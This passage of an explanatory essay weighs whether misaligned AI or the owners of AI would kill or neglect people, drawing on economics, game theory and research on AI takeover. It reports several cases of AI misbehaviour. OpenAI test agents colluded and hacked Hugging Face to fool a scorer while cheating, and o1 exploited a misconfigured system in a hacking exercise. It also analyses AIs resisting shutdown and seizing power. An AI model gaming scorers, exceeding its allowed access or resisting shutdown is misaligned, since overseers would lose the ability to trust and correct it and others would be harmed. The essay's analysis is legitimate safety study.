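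The philosopher David Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* examines Benson-Tilsen and Soares' model and other attempts to prove that AIs would seek power. Benson-Tilsen and Soares' theorem assumes an agent that maximises, so it can't be evidence that real AIs will be maximisers, and they don't claim that it is. They recommend either not building such agents or giving them goals that include what people care about.

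The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the case for expecting an AI catastrophe uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. When its supporters say that an AI could outwit humanity, they mean general intelligence, which in people includes the ability to reflect on whether a goal is worth having. When they say that an intelligent AI could have any goal, they mean only skill at finding ways to achieve it. An AI with only that skill might not be able to take over the world, while one with general intelligence might reconsider a goal such as making as many paperclips as possible.

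Bostrom's paper contains a reply. He uses the narrower sense of "intelligence" deliberately, because he wants to predict what systems will do. He argues that even if there are moral facts that any fully rational being would act on, a system could lack whatever is needed to grasp them and still plan well enough to be extremely powerful. Müller and Cannon could answer that nobody knows whether such a system can be built. But an AI could also reflect on its goals and pursue them anyway, as people often do, and OpenAI's agents did something like this in the summer of 2026.

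### What OpenAI's agents wanted from Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had given them hacking exercises, some of which were accidentally impossible. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI trying to find out why. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the right answers by cheating, but believed that the scorer would check how they had got them, although OpenAI had never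 set up such a check. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face that would help them fool the scorer.

This is a real case of harm as a means to an end. The agents targeted Hugging Face because it had something they thought would help them, not because they had a grudge against it. Omohundro's chess robot breaks into other machines for much the same reason.

The agents' reasoning also bears on Müller and Cannon's objection. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway because they thought it would help with the cheating and were inclined to help their peers. However, the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, quotes an agent that called the operation malicious and refused to take part.

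In other ways, the agents were unlike the chess robot. Some risked ruining their own tasks in experiments, or ended their own runs early, so that other agents could learn something. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writes that they were often eager to help one another even when this did nothing for their own task. Some had little to lose, because they believed the scorer would fail them anyway. Bostrom had also suggested that software agents might care less about the survival of one copy than about the survival of their goals. Still, anyone who expected every AI to try to preserve itself would have predicted these agents' behavior poorly.

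The investigators found no sign that the agents wanted to hurt people. In a summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026) says that the agents rarely seemed motivated even to deceive humans, since they aimed nearly all their trickery at the scorer. But the agents never had to choose between a better score and someone's life, and the investigators didn't study whether they would have done worse things in other circumstances. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and there was so much material that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to often unreliable AI agents.

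Cotra considers the incident more than halfway to a full takeover by AI, because a similar group with larger ambitions might hide inside an AI company and gradually gain control of it. A commenter on her essay suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was just trying very hard to complete its task. The two views are compatible. Omohundro warned about an AI that tries very hard to complete its task with little regard for the damage it causes. The incident makes that part of his argument more believable, but it is weak evidence about whether such an AI would kill, because hacking a company for a better score is far less extreme than killing people for their land.

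### Why the old and the poor would not be singled out

If the argument from instrumental goals is sound, advanced AI threatens everyone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares put all of humanity in a single region, and their agent's choices don't depend on who lives there. If pensioners and programmers each had their own region, an agent that was indifferent to both groups and had enough uses for the energy would burn both regions.

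The order in which people died might still depend on where they lived. An AI not yet strong enough to defeat everyone might start with land whose inhabitants were least able to defend it, and many of them would probably be poor. But it would choose them for their weak defences, so a rich town without any would be just as likely a target. Once the AI was strong enough, it would attack everyone else too.

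The Bit Universe does allow a kind of selection. An agent that cares about both regions, but more about one, would burn bits in the region it cares about less to improve the other. An AI that valued programmers' lives more than pensioners' lives could likewise sacrifice pensioners, but the argument from instrumental goals gives no reason to expect that preference.

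## Would killing people cost an AI less than sparing them?

An AI that wanted people's land would have to decide what to do about the people living on it. It could kill them, or take what it needs and leave them to survive if they can. It could also keep them, using some of its own resources to feed and shelter them and getting nothing back, or it could trade with them. Which option would take the fewest resources depends mostly on how easily the AI could win a fight, but it might choose one that takes more if it cares about people at all.

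### What a person could sell to an AI

Comparative advantage gives economists a reason to expect trade even between very unequal partners. A person has a comparative advantage in making something if they give up less of other goods to make it than someone else would, and they can have one even if they are worse at making everything. The economist David Ricardo used the idea two centuries ago to explain trade between countries.

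Suppose an AI can make 1,000 chips or 1,000 meals in an hour, while a person can make 1 chip or 10 meals. The AI is better at both, but it gives up one chip for every meal it cooks, while the person gives up only a tenth of a chip. If the AI needs meals, perhaps to sell to other people, both gain from trading at any price between a tenth of a chip and one chip per meal. At half a chip per meal, a person who cooks 80 meals in an eight-hour day earns 40 chips, when she could have made only 8 by herself. The AI gets 80 meals for 40 chips, instead of giving up 80 chips to cook them itself.

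Those 80 chips are the most her day's work could save the AI, even if it paid her nothing. Suppose the AI could make 200 chips a day with the land and energy that feed her. If it can take that land and energy, it gains 200 chips and loses at most 80, so it is at least 120 chips a day better off without her. She still has a comparative advantage in cooking, but it doesn't protect her. Ricardo's argument assumes that both sides respect each other's property, so it compares trading with not trading and leaves out robbery.

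Yudkowsky makes the same objection in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). He writes that the theorem assumes everyone's labour continues to exist. Like Wright, he points to the Europeans who settled the Americas, for whom the land could be worth more than its inhabitants' labour.

If the AI would lose more than 120 chips a day overcoming the cook's resistance and guarding her land, it might do better to trade with her than to rob her. Once it had the land, it would gain nothing by killing her unless she was a threat. It could ignore her, and she would probably starve.

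It could also take her land and keep her alive. If the AI gave up one chip for each meal it cooked, and those meals needed little land, feeding her three times a day would leave it 197 chips ahead instead of 200. To do this, it would have to value her life at 3 chips a day, far less than it would lose by leaving her farm alone.

People who expect that AI wouldn't trade with us at all often compare us to ants. The AI researcher Katja Grace questioned this comparison in her essay *We Don't Trade With Ants*. She argued that ants could do useful work for us, such as cleaning places we can't reach, and that the main reason we don't hire them is that we can't talk to them, whereas an AI could talk to us.

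In *But why would the AI kill us?*, written partly as a reply to Grace, Soares argues that a capable enough AI would stop trading with you once it could rearrange your atoms into a better trading partner. In the cooking example, the AI might replace the cook and her farm with an automatic kitchen. Grace gives a good reason to think that people would have something to offer, but what they offered would also have to be worth more to the AI than any other use of the resources that keep them alive.

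### What human work would be worth

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo models an economy in which computing power keeps growing and computers can do every kind of work if they have enough of it. He concludes that wages would end up no higher than the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker. If replacing a nurse for a day takes 500 units of computing power, and each unit could otherwise produce 20 cents' worth of goods, no employer would pay the nurse more than $100 a day. The cook faces the same limit, since her 80 meals are worth only the 80 chips the AI would give up to cook them itself.

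Restrepo separates "bottleneck" work that the economy needs to keep growing, such as producing energy, from "supplementary" work, such as hospitality. Machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, although people may work alongside them. Any bottleneck job that only humans did would hold back growth, because the number of humans is limited while the machines' output keeps growing. Ricardo's principle therefore doesn't leave any of these jobs entirely to humans. People might keep some supplementary jobs to themselves, but only because their wages would be too low to make automating those jobs worthwhile.

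In this model, labour's share of national income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the world's computers could eventually perform 10⁵⁴. Even at 10¹⁸ each, eight billion brains would supply less than one part in 10²⁶ of that total.

Total wages, however, would be at least as high as before AI. To prove this, Restrepo imagines a group of workers who move to a zone without AI. They could produce as much there as they did before, so a competitive economy must pay them at least that much to stay. The proof fails if they also need something scarce, such as land, because they would have to outbid those who want it for AI. Restrepo thinks any loss would be limited, because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, the combined income from wages and land would still rise, and people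 own the land. But if an AI could take the land, people could not count on that income.

Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that in the automated economy he describes, "we would not be missed". He means that output would hardly fall, and he doesn't suggest that anyone would want us gone.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, is more pessimistic. Matthew Barnett, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, starts from a standard formula for an economy's output:

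Y = A · Lᵃ · Kᵇ

Here Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour and K is capital, such as factories and roads. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is a · A · Lᵃ⁻¹ · Kᵇ. An AI that can do any job counts as labour. Suppose that a and b are both one half and that AIs make the workforce a hundred times larger. If nothing else changes, the wage falls to a tenth of what it was, but if capital also grows a hundredfold, the wage stays the same.

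Nobody can multiply land in this way. Suppose production also depends on land, with exponents of a half for labour and a quarter each for capital and land. If labour and capital both grow 10,000-fold on the same land, the wage again falls to a tenth. Better technology could make up the difference, and Barnett thinks it might for many years. He doesn't expect it to do so forever, because productivity growing by 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

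In an economy with only human workers, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because some workers starve and employers have to pay the rest more. AIs would remove this floor if they could do the same work on less energy than a human body needs. Barnett guesses that human wages have about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence by 2045, and a two in three chance by 2125. He argues that comparative advantage doesn't prevent this, because it shows only that people gain something by working, which may not be enough to feed them.

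Robots cheap enough to push wages down to pennies would also lower the price of anything made mostly by labour. Food might still be expensive because it also needs land, and Barnett describes a future, much like Critch and Tsimerman's starvation story, in which AIs outbid farmers for land. He admits that this particular scenario is speculative.

In his talk *The economics of transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek agrees with part of both accounts. He thinks wages will probably rise until automation passes a threshold, then suddenly collapse. He also argues that no economic law forces technology to create jobs, and that it did so in the past only because human workers were scarce.

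Neither Restrepo nor Barnett predicts mass death. Barnett says he isn't arguing that people will starve, because they could live on dividends, government welfare or charity. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people vastly better off even as wages collapse, partly because people also earn income from investments. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have an interest in this conclusion. Their conclusion is consistent with the economics, but dividends and pensions are worth something only while those in power honour them. Barnett warns that people might lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution.

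### Why each side might strike first

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Peter Salib, a law professor in Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher in Hong Kong, argue that the law should let AIs own property, to give powerful AIs a reason to respect people's property. They focus mainly on AIs of very roughly human ability, which would have some chance of defeating humanity but might lose.

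Under present law, an AI belongs to the company that made it. If the AI shares 40% of the company's goals, the company would gladly switch it off and replace it with one that shares 80%. The AI therefore has the same reason to resist as Omohundro's chess robot. The police and the army would take the company's side, so the AI also has a reason to disable them. Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't deter it much, because it already expects to be switched off.

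Salib and Goldstein describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both sides would be better off at peace, but each does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. The payoffs below are invented to fit that description. The first number in each pair is the humans' payoff, and the second is the AI's.

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
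| **Humans attack** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the AI doesn't attack, humans get a payoff of 4 by attacking and 3 by leaving it alone. If the AI attacks, humans get 2 by attacking too and 1 by doing nothing. The AI faces the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if neither attacked.

A treaty between the two sides wouldn't solve the problem, because if one side destroyed the other, nobody would be left to enforce it. A right not to be switched off would also do little. The AI couldn't trust humans to keep honouring it as AIs became more capable, and humans would lose whatever the AI gained from it.

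Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as companies already can. People might promise an AI some computing power in exchange for a cure for a cancer. A court could enforce a bargain of that size. Both sides would gain from such bargains, but a war between them would end the trade.

Suppose the bargains are worth 2 to each side, which raises the payoffs for peace from 3 to 5. Attacking a peaceful partner still brings only 4, so neither side has a reason to attack a partner it trusts. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because it gets 2 instead of 1. With these numbers, trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. Salib and Goldstein argue that the law could still help by giving everyone the same expectations about what the others will do.

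Their model treats humanity as one player and AIs as another, and they point out that this hides a danger. A company that shuts down an AI gets the benefit, but the AI might retaliate against anyone who would take the company's side. One reckless company could therefore provoke a war that most people would have given something up to avoid.

In the model, trade might also protect people with nothing to sell. An AI that profits from trading with a surgeon has a reason not to kill her retired father if she and others like her would respond by refusing to trade or fighting back. That protection would last only as long as people who could trade were willing to defend those who could not.

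Salib and Goldstein accept that a far more powerful AI might need nothing from people and face no risk in destroying them. Neither trade nor the threat of war would then restrain it, and people's survival would depend on whether it was willing to give up even a little to keep them alive.

### A little sunlight

Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI indifferent to people would not spare them. It wouldn't need to attack anyone, because the Earth would freeze if the AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors. People sometimes reply that the universe is full of energy, so the AI could leave our planet alone and mine asteroids. Soares answers that it could use both the asteroids and the Earth, and would harvest the Earth's living matter as long as that yielded more energy than it took to collect.

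Yudkowsky estimates how much energy an AI would give up by sparing us. The Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that left a gap in its solar collectors to let that light through would lose that fraction of its energy. The French businessman Bernard Arnault had roughly $170 billion, and the same fraction of his fortune is about $77. But Arnault won't send you $77 just because he would hardly miss it. He also won't pay you $77 for a biscuit if he can buy one for less elsewhere.

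The argument requires an AI that wants all the sunlight. Yudkowsky expects one because companies train AIs to keep working at hard problems and would replace any AI that was content with a few gigawatts. His example is o1, an OpenAI model released in 2024. In one hacking exercise, the program o1 was supposed to break into failed to start. The model found a badly configured control system, used it to start a new copy of the program, and had that copy reveal the answer. This shows that a trained AI can be very persistent, but it is weak evidence that an AI would want ever more energy, because o1 was looking for only one answer.

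In a comment below Soares' essay, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that the essay leaves out how little an AI would gain by killing everyone. He guessed that doing so would increase its resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment, on strangers they hardly care about and on honouring gods they don't believe in. If the gain is that small, even a very slight preference for keeping people alive would outweigh it. Christiano thought nobody could be confident that an AI would lack such a preference, because training tends to produce messy preferences.

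The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Yudkowsky writes in his essay on sunlight that Arnault could spend $77 on something if he wanted to, and that his wealth has very little to do with whether he would. Christiano agrees that an AI with no concern for people might kill them for their resources, though he thinks other causes of death are more likely. They disagree about how easily an AI would come to care a little about people. Soares thinks making an AI care a little is almost as hard as making it share our goals completely. Christiano replied that Soares and Yudkowsky had never given a plausible argument for being so sure.

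Neither side has much evidence. Christiano's examples come from humans, who evolved to care about others, and an AI might not share that concern. Soares admitted in the same exchange that he hadn't thought about the question much, and he considered it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans. But he doubted this would save us, because people who protect a forest may still change it to suit their tastes, and an AI might similarly replace humans with creatures it liked better.

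An AI that expected to meet aliens might also keep humans alive, or at least store scans of their brains, in case the aliens wanted to buy them. Soares finds the sale of brain scans plausible, but this is a weak argument for sparing people because nobody knows whether such aliens exist.

### How many people would die in a takeover

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's notes on fatalities, used these considerations to make a rough estimate of the deaths if misaligned AIs seized power. He puts the expected death toll at about 50% of the people now alive, and the chance of everyone dying at around 25%. The 50% is an average over outcomes that range from almost everyone surviving to nobody surviving.

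| Cause of death | Chance that it kills everyone | Other estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | About 30% of people die on average |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't kill everyone | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |
| AIs that actively want people dead | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |

Greenblatt reasons about industrial expansion much as Christiano does. Keeping people alive would probably delay the AIs' growth by less than a month, and they would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. He thinks it about 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a slight reason to accept this loss, because they cared a little about people or expected someone to compensate them.

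A slight reason to spare people might not be enough. The AIs might be too impatient to accept a month's delay, or competing too fiercely to slow down. They might also never get round to such a minor task, much as people neglect easy things they would quite like to do. With these possibilities in mind, Greenblatt puts the chance that a slight reason exists and is enough at about 70%. He raises that figure somewhat to account for AIs that care more strongly or don't want to expand quickly, which leaves roughly a 25% chance that expansion would kill a large share of humanity.

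An AI's slight concern for people would protect them much less during the takeover itself, when a weaker AI might kill more people than a stronger one because it would be less sure of winning. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Growing a few days faster would gain AIs as a whole almost nothing in the long run, but it could give one AI a much larger share at its rivals' expense.

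Survival might not be pleasant. Greenblatt points out that an AI that cares slightly about people might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter. But he defines death broadly, to include altering someone's mind so drastically, without consent, that they become a very different person.

He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative, and the estimates depend heavily on the 85%. A commenter put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15%, which would imply that most people die in most takeovers. The commenter argued that developers skilled enough to make an AI care about people for their own sake would probably have prevented the takeover. This is a strong objection to relying on an AI's kindness, but it is weaker if training can produce a little concern by accident.

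If Greenblatt is right about how much sparing people would set an AI back, it would gain almost nothing by sparing only useful people. Most of the setback comes from delay, and keeping a planet or a shelter habitable would take about as long for seven billion people as for eight. An AI in a close race with its rivals might still withhold resources from the people who need the most care. Without that pressure, it would leave pensioners to die only if it wanted them dead or cared about some kinds of people and not others.

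## Would the people who control AI eliminate those they no longer need?

The people who own an advanced AI could have reasons to prefer a programmer to a pensioner, even if the AI has none. Some people resent paying for strangers, look down on the poor, or fear that the poor will take what they have. Until now, owners and rulers who felt this way have still needed other people to work, pay taxes and fight for them. The writers who worry most about this danger think that ordinary people owe much of their safety to being needed, and that advanced AI would end that need.

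### From welfare to walls to massacre

Peter Frase first described exterminism in an essay, also called *Four Futures*, which he wrote around the time of the Occupy Wall Street protests of 2011. He assumes that machines can do all the work. The kind of society that follows depends on whether energy and raw materials are plentiful, and on whether people share them as equals or an elite controls them.

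| | Plentiful resources | Scarce resources |
|---|---|---|
| **Equality** | Communism: people take what they want | Socialism: everyone gets a ration |
| **Hierarchy** | Rentism: owners charge fees for using their designs | Exterminism: the elite kills the rest |

Exterminism therefore needs both hierarchy and scarcity. Frase uses "scarcity" to mean too little for everyone to live as today's rich do, rather than famine.

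Under capitalism, Frase writes, workers and owners have opposed interests but depend on each other, because workers need wages and owners need people to run the factories. Once robots run the factories, the owners no longer need the workers, but they still live among a large, poor population that might rise up and seize their property. He thinks the owners could respond in three ways, and that the first two wouldn't last.

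The rich could buy off the poor with welfare. When resources are scarce, this leaves less for the rich, and Frase expects the poor to keep demanding more until the rich again fear losing everything. He believes roughly this happened at the height of the welfare state, when employers began to worry about their profits and their control of the workplace.

The rich could instead retreat to gated communities and private islands, guarded by drones and private soldiers. Frase calls this an "enclave society", a term he borrows from the sociologist Bryan Turner. He considers it unstable too, because the guards might one day fail to hold the poor back. The poor would remain a danger as long as they lived, and nobody would need their work. That leaves the third response, "the genocidal war of the rich against the poor".

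Frase admits that this may sound like a comic-book villain's plan, but he doubts that a world that has seen the holocausts of the twentieth century can rule it out. He presents it as a possibility rather than a prediction. He calls his four futures ideal types, meaning deliberately simplified portraits, and says that real societies fall somewhere between them.

In his account the rich kill out of fear, not because people cost more to support than they produce. A crowd of unemployed 25-year-olds might threaten them, but a bedridden man of 85 would not. Exterminism is therefore more a massacre of enemies than a cull, although a war against a whole class would kill its old people too.

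The step from enclaves to killing is the weakest part of the argument. Drones good enough to kill millions of people could presumably also guard an island. Frase could answer that the guards have to succeed every year. If they had a 1% chance of failing each year, they would have about a 40% chance of failing at least once in fifty years, and a massacre would remove that risk permanently. But a massacre would also give the poor, who might otherwise have stayed at home, a reason to fight to the death, and it might bring in foreign armies. Frase doesn't show that the elite would find killing the poor safer than guarding their enclaves.

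His example of the welfare state also counts against him. By his own account, employers came to fear that welfare was reducing their profits and control, yet no massacre followed. He could correctly reply that they still needed workers, but then the example doesn't show what they would have done if they hadn't.

### What plenty would change

If resources are plentiful, Frase predicts rentism. Even if anyone with the right machine could make a cup of tea out of almost nothing, whoever legally owned the tea's design could still charge a fee for each cup. These owners would no longer need people as workers but would need them as customers.

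Customers without wages can't pay fees, so Frase expects the owners to need some way of giving people money, such as a guaranteed income funded by taxes on profits. Each company would want the others to pay for it. He therefore doesn't expect rentism to run smoothly, but the owners' need for paying customers gives them a reason to keep people alive and solvent.

Frase asks why owners who could make anything they wanted would charge fees. One of his answers is that they enjoy power over others. Hedge fund managers who earn a billion dollars in a year can't spend it on themselves, yet they come back for more. An elite with that motive might hire many servants purely to display its status. This would humiliate the servants, but an elite that wants people to look up to it can't kill everyone else.

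Advanced AI would probably make most goods cheaper, which would make it easier to buy people off. A rich elite could still create scarcity, for instance by wanting all farmland for data centres, and Barnett's warning that AIs might outbid farmers for land also applies to human owners of AI. Rivalry could create scarcity too, because a government that spends its AI income on pensions has less to spend on its army than a neighbour that lets its pensioners starve. Abundance therefore makes exterminism less likely but does not rule it out, because how much is enough depends on what the owners want and whom they are competing with.

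### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) also expect that the powerful will no longer need ordinary people, but they predict a less violent outcome. They argue that states and companies that rely on AI for their income will no longer have an incentive to invest in ordinary people.

The name refers to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government funded by taxes on its people's work gets more money when they earn more, so it has a reason to pay for schools, roads and hospitals. That reason is weaker for a government funded by resource rent, meaning income from owning something such as an oil field, because it gets its money whether or not its people are educated.

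AI would bring this about in stages. Companies would first stop hiring junior staff, then replace employees from the bottom up until only the directors, or nobody, remained. Machines would eventually outperform even the most gifted people, so a poor person could no longer rise through talent. Income would go to whoever owned the AI, the land and the power stations. Governments would tax those owners instead of workers, and would gain nothing from educating or looking after anyone else.

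Drago and Laine call the result disempowerment. Most people would at best live on the charity of the powerful, and at worst be eliminated by neglect, because they couldn't earn enough to survive and nobody would help them. They deny that this is inevitable, and propose spreading control of AI widely and strengthening democratic institutions before the incentives change.

Oil states provide some evidence about how governments behave when they don't depend on their people's work. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, compare two whose resource rents were slightly more than $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and neither had changed its autocratic ruler since that decade.

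| | Early deaths per 1,000 births, 1971 | Early deaths per 1,000 births, 2010 | Regional average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oman | 159 | 9 | 32 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 263 | 109 | 89 |

Oman's sultan used oil money to expand public services. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's small circle kept the oil wealth and most people stayed extremely poor. The difference of about 100 deaths per 1,000 births suggests how lethal neglect can be, although Equatorial Guinea started out worse off.

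Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to what rulers needed to do to stay in power. Other things being equal, they expect oil-rich regimes to keep the money for a few insiders, but rulers who face a credible threat of revolt build welfare states to pacify the population. They find this pattern in most of the Gulf monarchies. So a ruler can provide generous welfare without needing workers or being kind.

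That is only partly reassuring, because a ruler with automated surveillance and drones might not have to fear revolt. Drago and Laine make this point, and add that a ruler who has bought people off can always go back to repressing them. Oman shows that resource income doesn't force a government to neglect its people, but advanced AI may remove the reason for Oman's generosity.

Norway shared its oil wealth for a different reason. It was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before anyone found oil there, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 for each inhabitant. Norwegians didn't have to threaten a revolt to benefit, because they could vote. This suggests it matters a great deal who controls the state when the new income arrives. But oil never removed the state's need for Norwegians to staff its offices, courts and army, and it is less clear that Norwegian institutions would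 last if AI did.

### When does a massacre pay?

In *Strategic Mass Killings*, the economists Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2015) calculate when killing people would be worth it to those in power during civil wars, a calculation missing from both *Four Futures* and *The Intelligence Curse*. They model a country where two groups compete for power and for income from natural resources, to find when it would be rational for one group to reduce the size of the other, whatever hatred or ideology its leaders might use to justify it.

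An earlier version of the paper, which Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2010) circulated under the same title, shows the trade-off most clearly. In it, the government gets revenue from taxes on work and from resources such as oil. The group that wins power divides this revenue, but must give each of the losers at least a certain fraction of an equal share. If the winners kill the losers, they no longer have to share the revenue with them. The government loses the taxes the losers would have paid but keeps the income from resources.

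Suppose there are 80 winners and 20 losers. Each person produces 1 unit a year and pays half of it in tax, so taxes bring in 50, and oil brings in another 50. If the winners kill all the losers, taxes fall to 40 and total revenue to 90, but the winners keep all of it. They gain only if they would otherwise have had to give the losers more than 10.

| What the winners must give the losers | Winners' revenue if they spare them | Winners' revenue if they kill them all |
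|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 90 |
| Half of an equal share | 90 | 90 |
| A full equal share | 80 | 90 |

A duty to share income can therefore make people less safe. Winners who can take everything have no financial reason to kill the losers, because doing so would only reduce the taxes they collect. But if they must treat the losers as equals, they can save 20 units by killing them and lose only 10 in taxes. Esteban and colleagues describe this as replacing discrimination with elimination. The duty might come from foreign donors, a move towards democracy, or the winners' own fear of another rebellion.

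The general condition is simple. Let f be the fraction of an equal share that the winners must give, t the tax rate, β the output of one person's labour, N the population and R the income from resources. Killing the whole losing group pays if

f > tβN / (tβN + R)

The right-hand side is the share of government revenue that comes from taxing work. In the example it is 50/100, or one half. Without oil it would be 1, and since f can't exceed 1, killing would never be profitable. As resource income grows, the right-hand side shrinks, so a weaker duty to share is enough to make killing profitable.

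Killing a few people may leave the winners worse off even where killing many would make them richer. Suppose the two groups have 50 members each, and the winners must give the losers 60% of an equal share. The winners keep 70 units if they spare everyone, about 69.7 if they kill 10 people, 70 if they kill 25, and 75 if they kill all 50. In the model, the winners therefore either kill no one or kill as many as they can get away with. Here, they would have no financial reason to start killing if a foreign army were certain to step in before the 25th death.

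These results imply that outsiders who insist on equal treatment for a defeated minority but won't act to stop a massacre could leave the minority worse off than if they had insisted on nothing. Morelli (2016), in *Incentives and constraints for mass killings*, warns that nobody can judge either kind of intervention without considering the country's economy and its social divisions.

Sharing income is not dangerous in every country with oil. Norway's citizens have roughly equal claims on state revenue, about 30% of which comes from oil. If revenue is 100, a majority of 80% receives 80. If it killed everyone else, it could keep 86, with 56 from taxes and 30 from oil. Norway therefore meets the condition for a profitable massacre, but nobody expects one, because courts, police, neighbours and the majority's own conscience all stand in the way. In this model, killing happens only if it is profitable,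 but whether it happens also depends on how much killing the winners can get away with.

### Productivity and the limit for peace

A February 2014 draft of the paper by Esteban and colleagues contains a formula for how large the resource income can become before peace breaks down. It covers the case in which those in power face no limit on what they can take. Peace holds as long as

R < (d − βN)(1 − δ) + δβNⱼ

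Here Nⱼ is the size of the ruling group and d is the cost of a war. The discount factor δ is how much income in the next period is worth compared with income now. If δ is 0.9, people value 10 units of income in the next period as much as 9 units now.

For example, a country might have a population of 100, a ruling group of 80, a war that would cost 50, and a discount factor of 0.9. If each person produces 1 unit, the first term is (50 − 100) × 0.1, or −5, and the second is 0.9 × 80, or 72, so the limit is 67. If each person produces 0.1 units, the terms are 4 and 7.2, so the limit is 11.2. A resource income of 50 falls between the two limits, so the country of productive workers is at peace and the country of unproductive ones is not.

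If people produced nothing, the limit would fall to 5, and only the cost of the war would discourage anyone from starting one. This is the closest economic theory comes to the fear that people become unsafe once machines replace them. Much as in Wright's argument about settlers, a fight over land or oil kills workers but does not destroy the land or oil, so it costs more when workers produce more.

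However, high labour productivity makes peace safer only if those who might start a war are patient enough. If the discount factor in the example were 0.5, the limit would be 15 for the productive country and 24 for the unproductive one. People who care little about the future have less reason to preserve workers for what they will produce later, and a productive country offers more to seize now.

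AI could push a country over the limit without making any worker less productive. If people still produced 1 unit each but AI brought in 1,000 units a year for whoever controlled the state, resource income would be far above the limit of 67. Wages would offer little protection here even if they held up under full automation, as Restrepo expects, because the danger comes from how large that income is compared with what people produce.

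### Evidence from civil wars

Esteban and colleagues count about 50 mass killings since the Second World War, in which between 12 and 25 million civilians died. They take their data from the Political Instability Task Force, a research group that tracks political violence. They note that scholars usually call a massacre a mass killing only if at least 50,000 civilians die.

In their most striking comparison, mass killings took place in 50 of 152 civil wars between 1960 and 2000, and in none of 23 wars between states. The model predicts this pattern. After a civil war, the winners usually have to share a country and its budget with the losers, so every survivor has a claim on that budget. After a war between states, the losers have their own government and no claim on the winners' budget.

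The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If wars between states had carried the same one-in-three risk as civil wars, the probability of finding no mass killings in 23 of them would have been about 1 in 10,000. But the difference could be due to guerrilla warfare rather than the claim on the budget. The political scientists Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay found that mass killings were more likely in civil wars where guerrillas were strong and had popular support. A government might kill villagers to deprive such guerrillas of food and shelter, whether or not it cared about sharing oil revenue.

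The statistical results in the published paper provide more direct support. Esteban and colleagues compared countries and also ethnic groups, and report that both analyses confirm the role of resources such as oil, gas and diamonds in mass killings. Comparing ethnic groups can help explain why a government attacks one minority and not another. But the groups already differ in many ways, so the comparison can't rule out every other reason for attacking them.

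Several earlier studies found that autocracies have committed more mass killings than democracies. Esteban and colleagues found that autocracy no longer had a statistically significant effect once they accounted for some other differences between countries and for the fact that killing in one year makes killing in the next more likely. This suggests that part of the apparent danger of autocracy comes from other features of autocratic countries, though it doesn't rule out that democracy offers some protection.

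They use Darfur, in western Sudan, to illustrate how the conditions can combine. The killings began in 2003, when Sudan was becoming a significant oil producer. Peace agreements elsewhere in the country had raised expectations of elections, which would have given the region's people a larger claim on the state. Productivity was low, the state was weak, and other countries seemed unlikely to intervene. Government-backed militias killed between 70,000 and 400,000 people and displaced about 1.8 million of the region's 6.5 million. The case fits the theory well, but they chose it as an illustration, so it is weaker evidence than the comparisons across many countries.

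Some governments have killed on this scale without facing armed opposition. Esteban and colleagues mention Stalin's Soviet Union, China during the Cultural Revolution, and Cambodia, where the state controlled most of the economy. This is worrying if AI would give a government similar control. But all three regimes depended on the labour of the people they ruled and killed many of them anyway, so being needed protected people much less than Frase or Drago and Laine suggest.

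Mass killings have been less common in richer countries, or most common in those with middling incomes, depending on the study. But even if AI made every country rich, people might not be safer. Countries have mostly become rich because their workers became more productive, which in the model favours peace as long as people are patient. Wealth from AI would act more like oil wealth, and there have been few very rich countries that barely needed their workers.

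### Owners of AI and owners of oil

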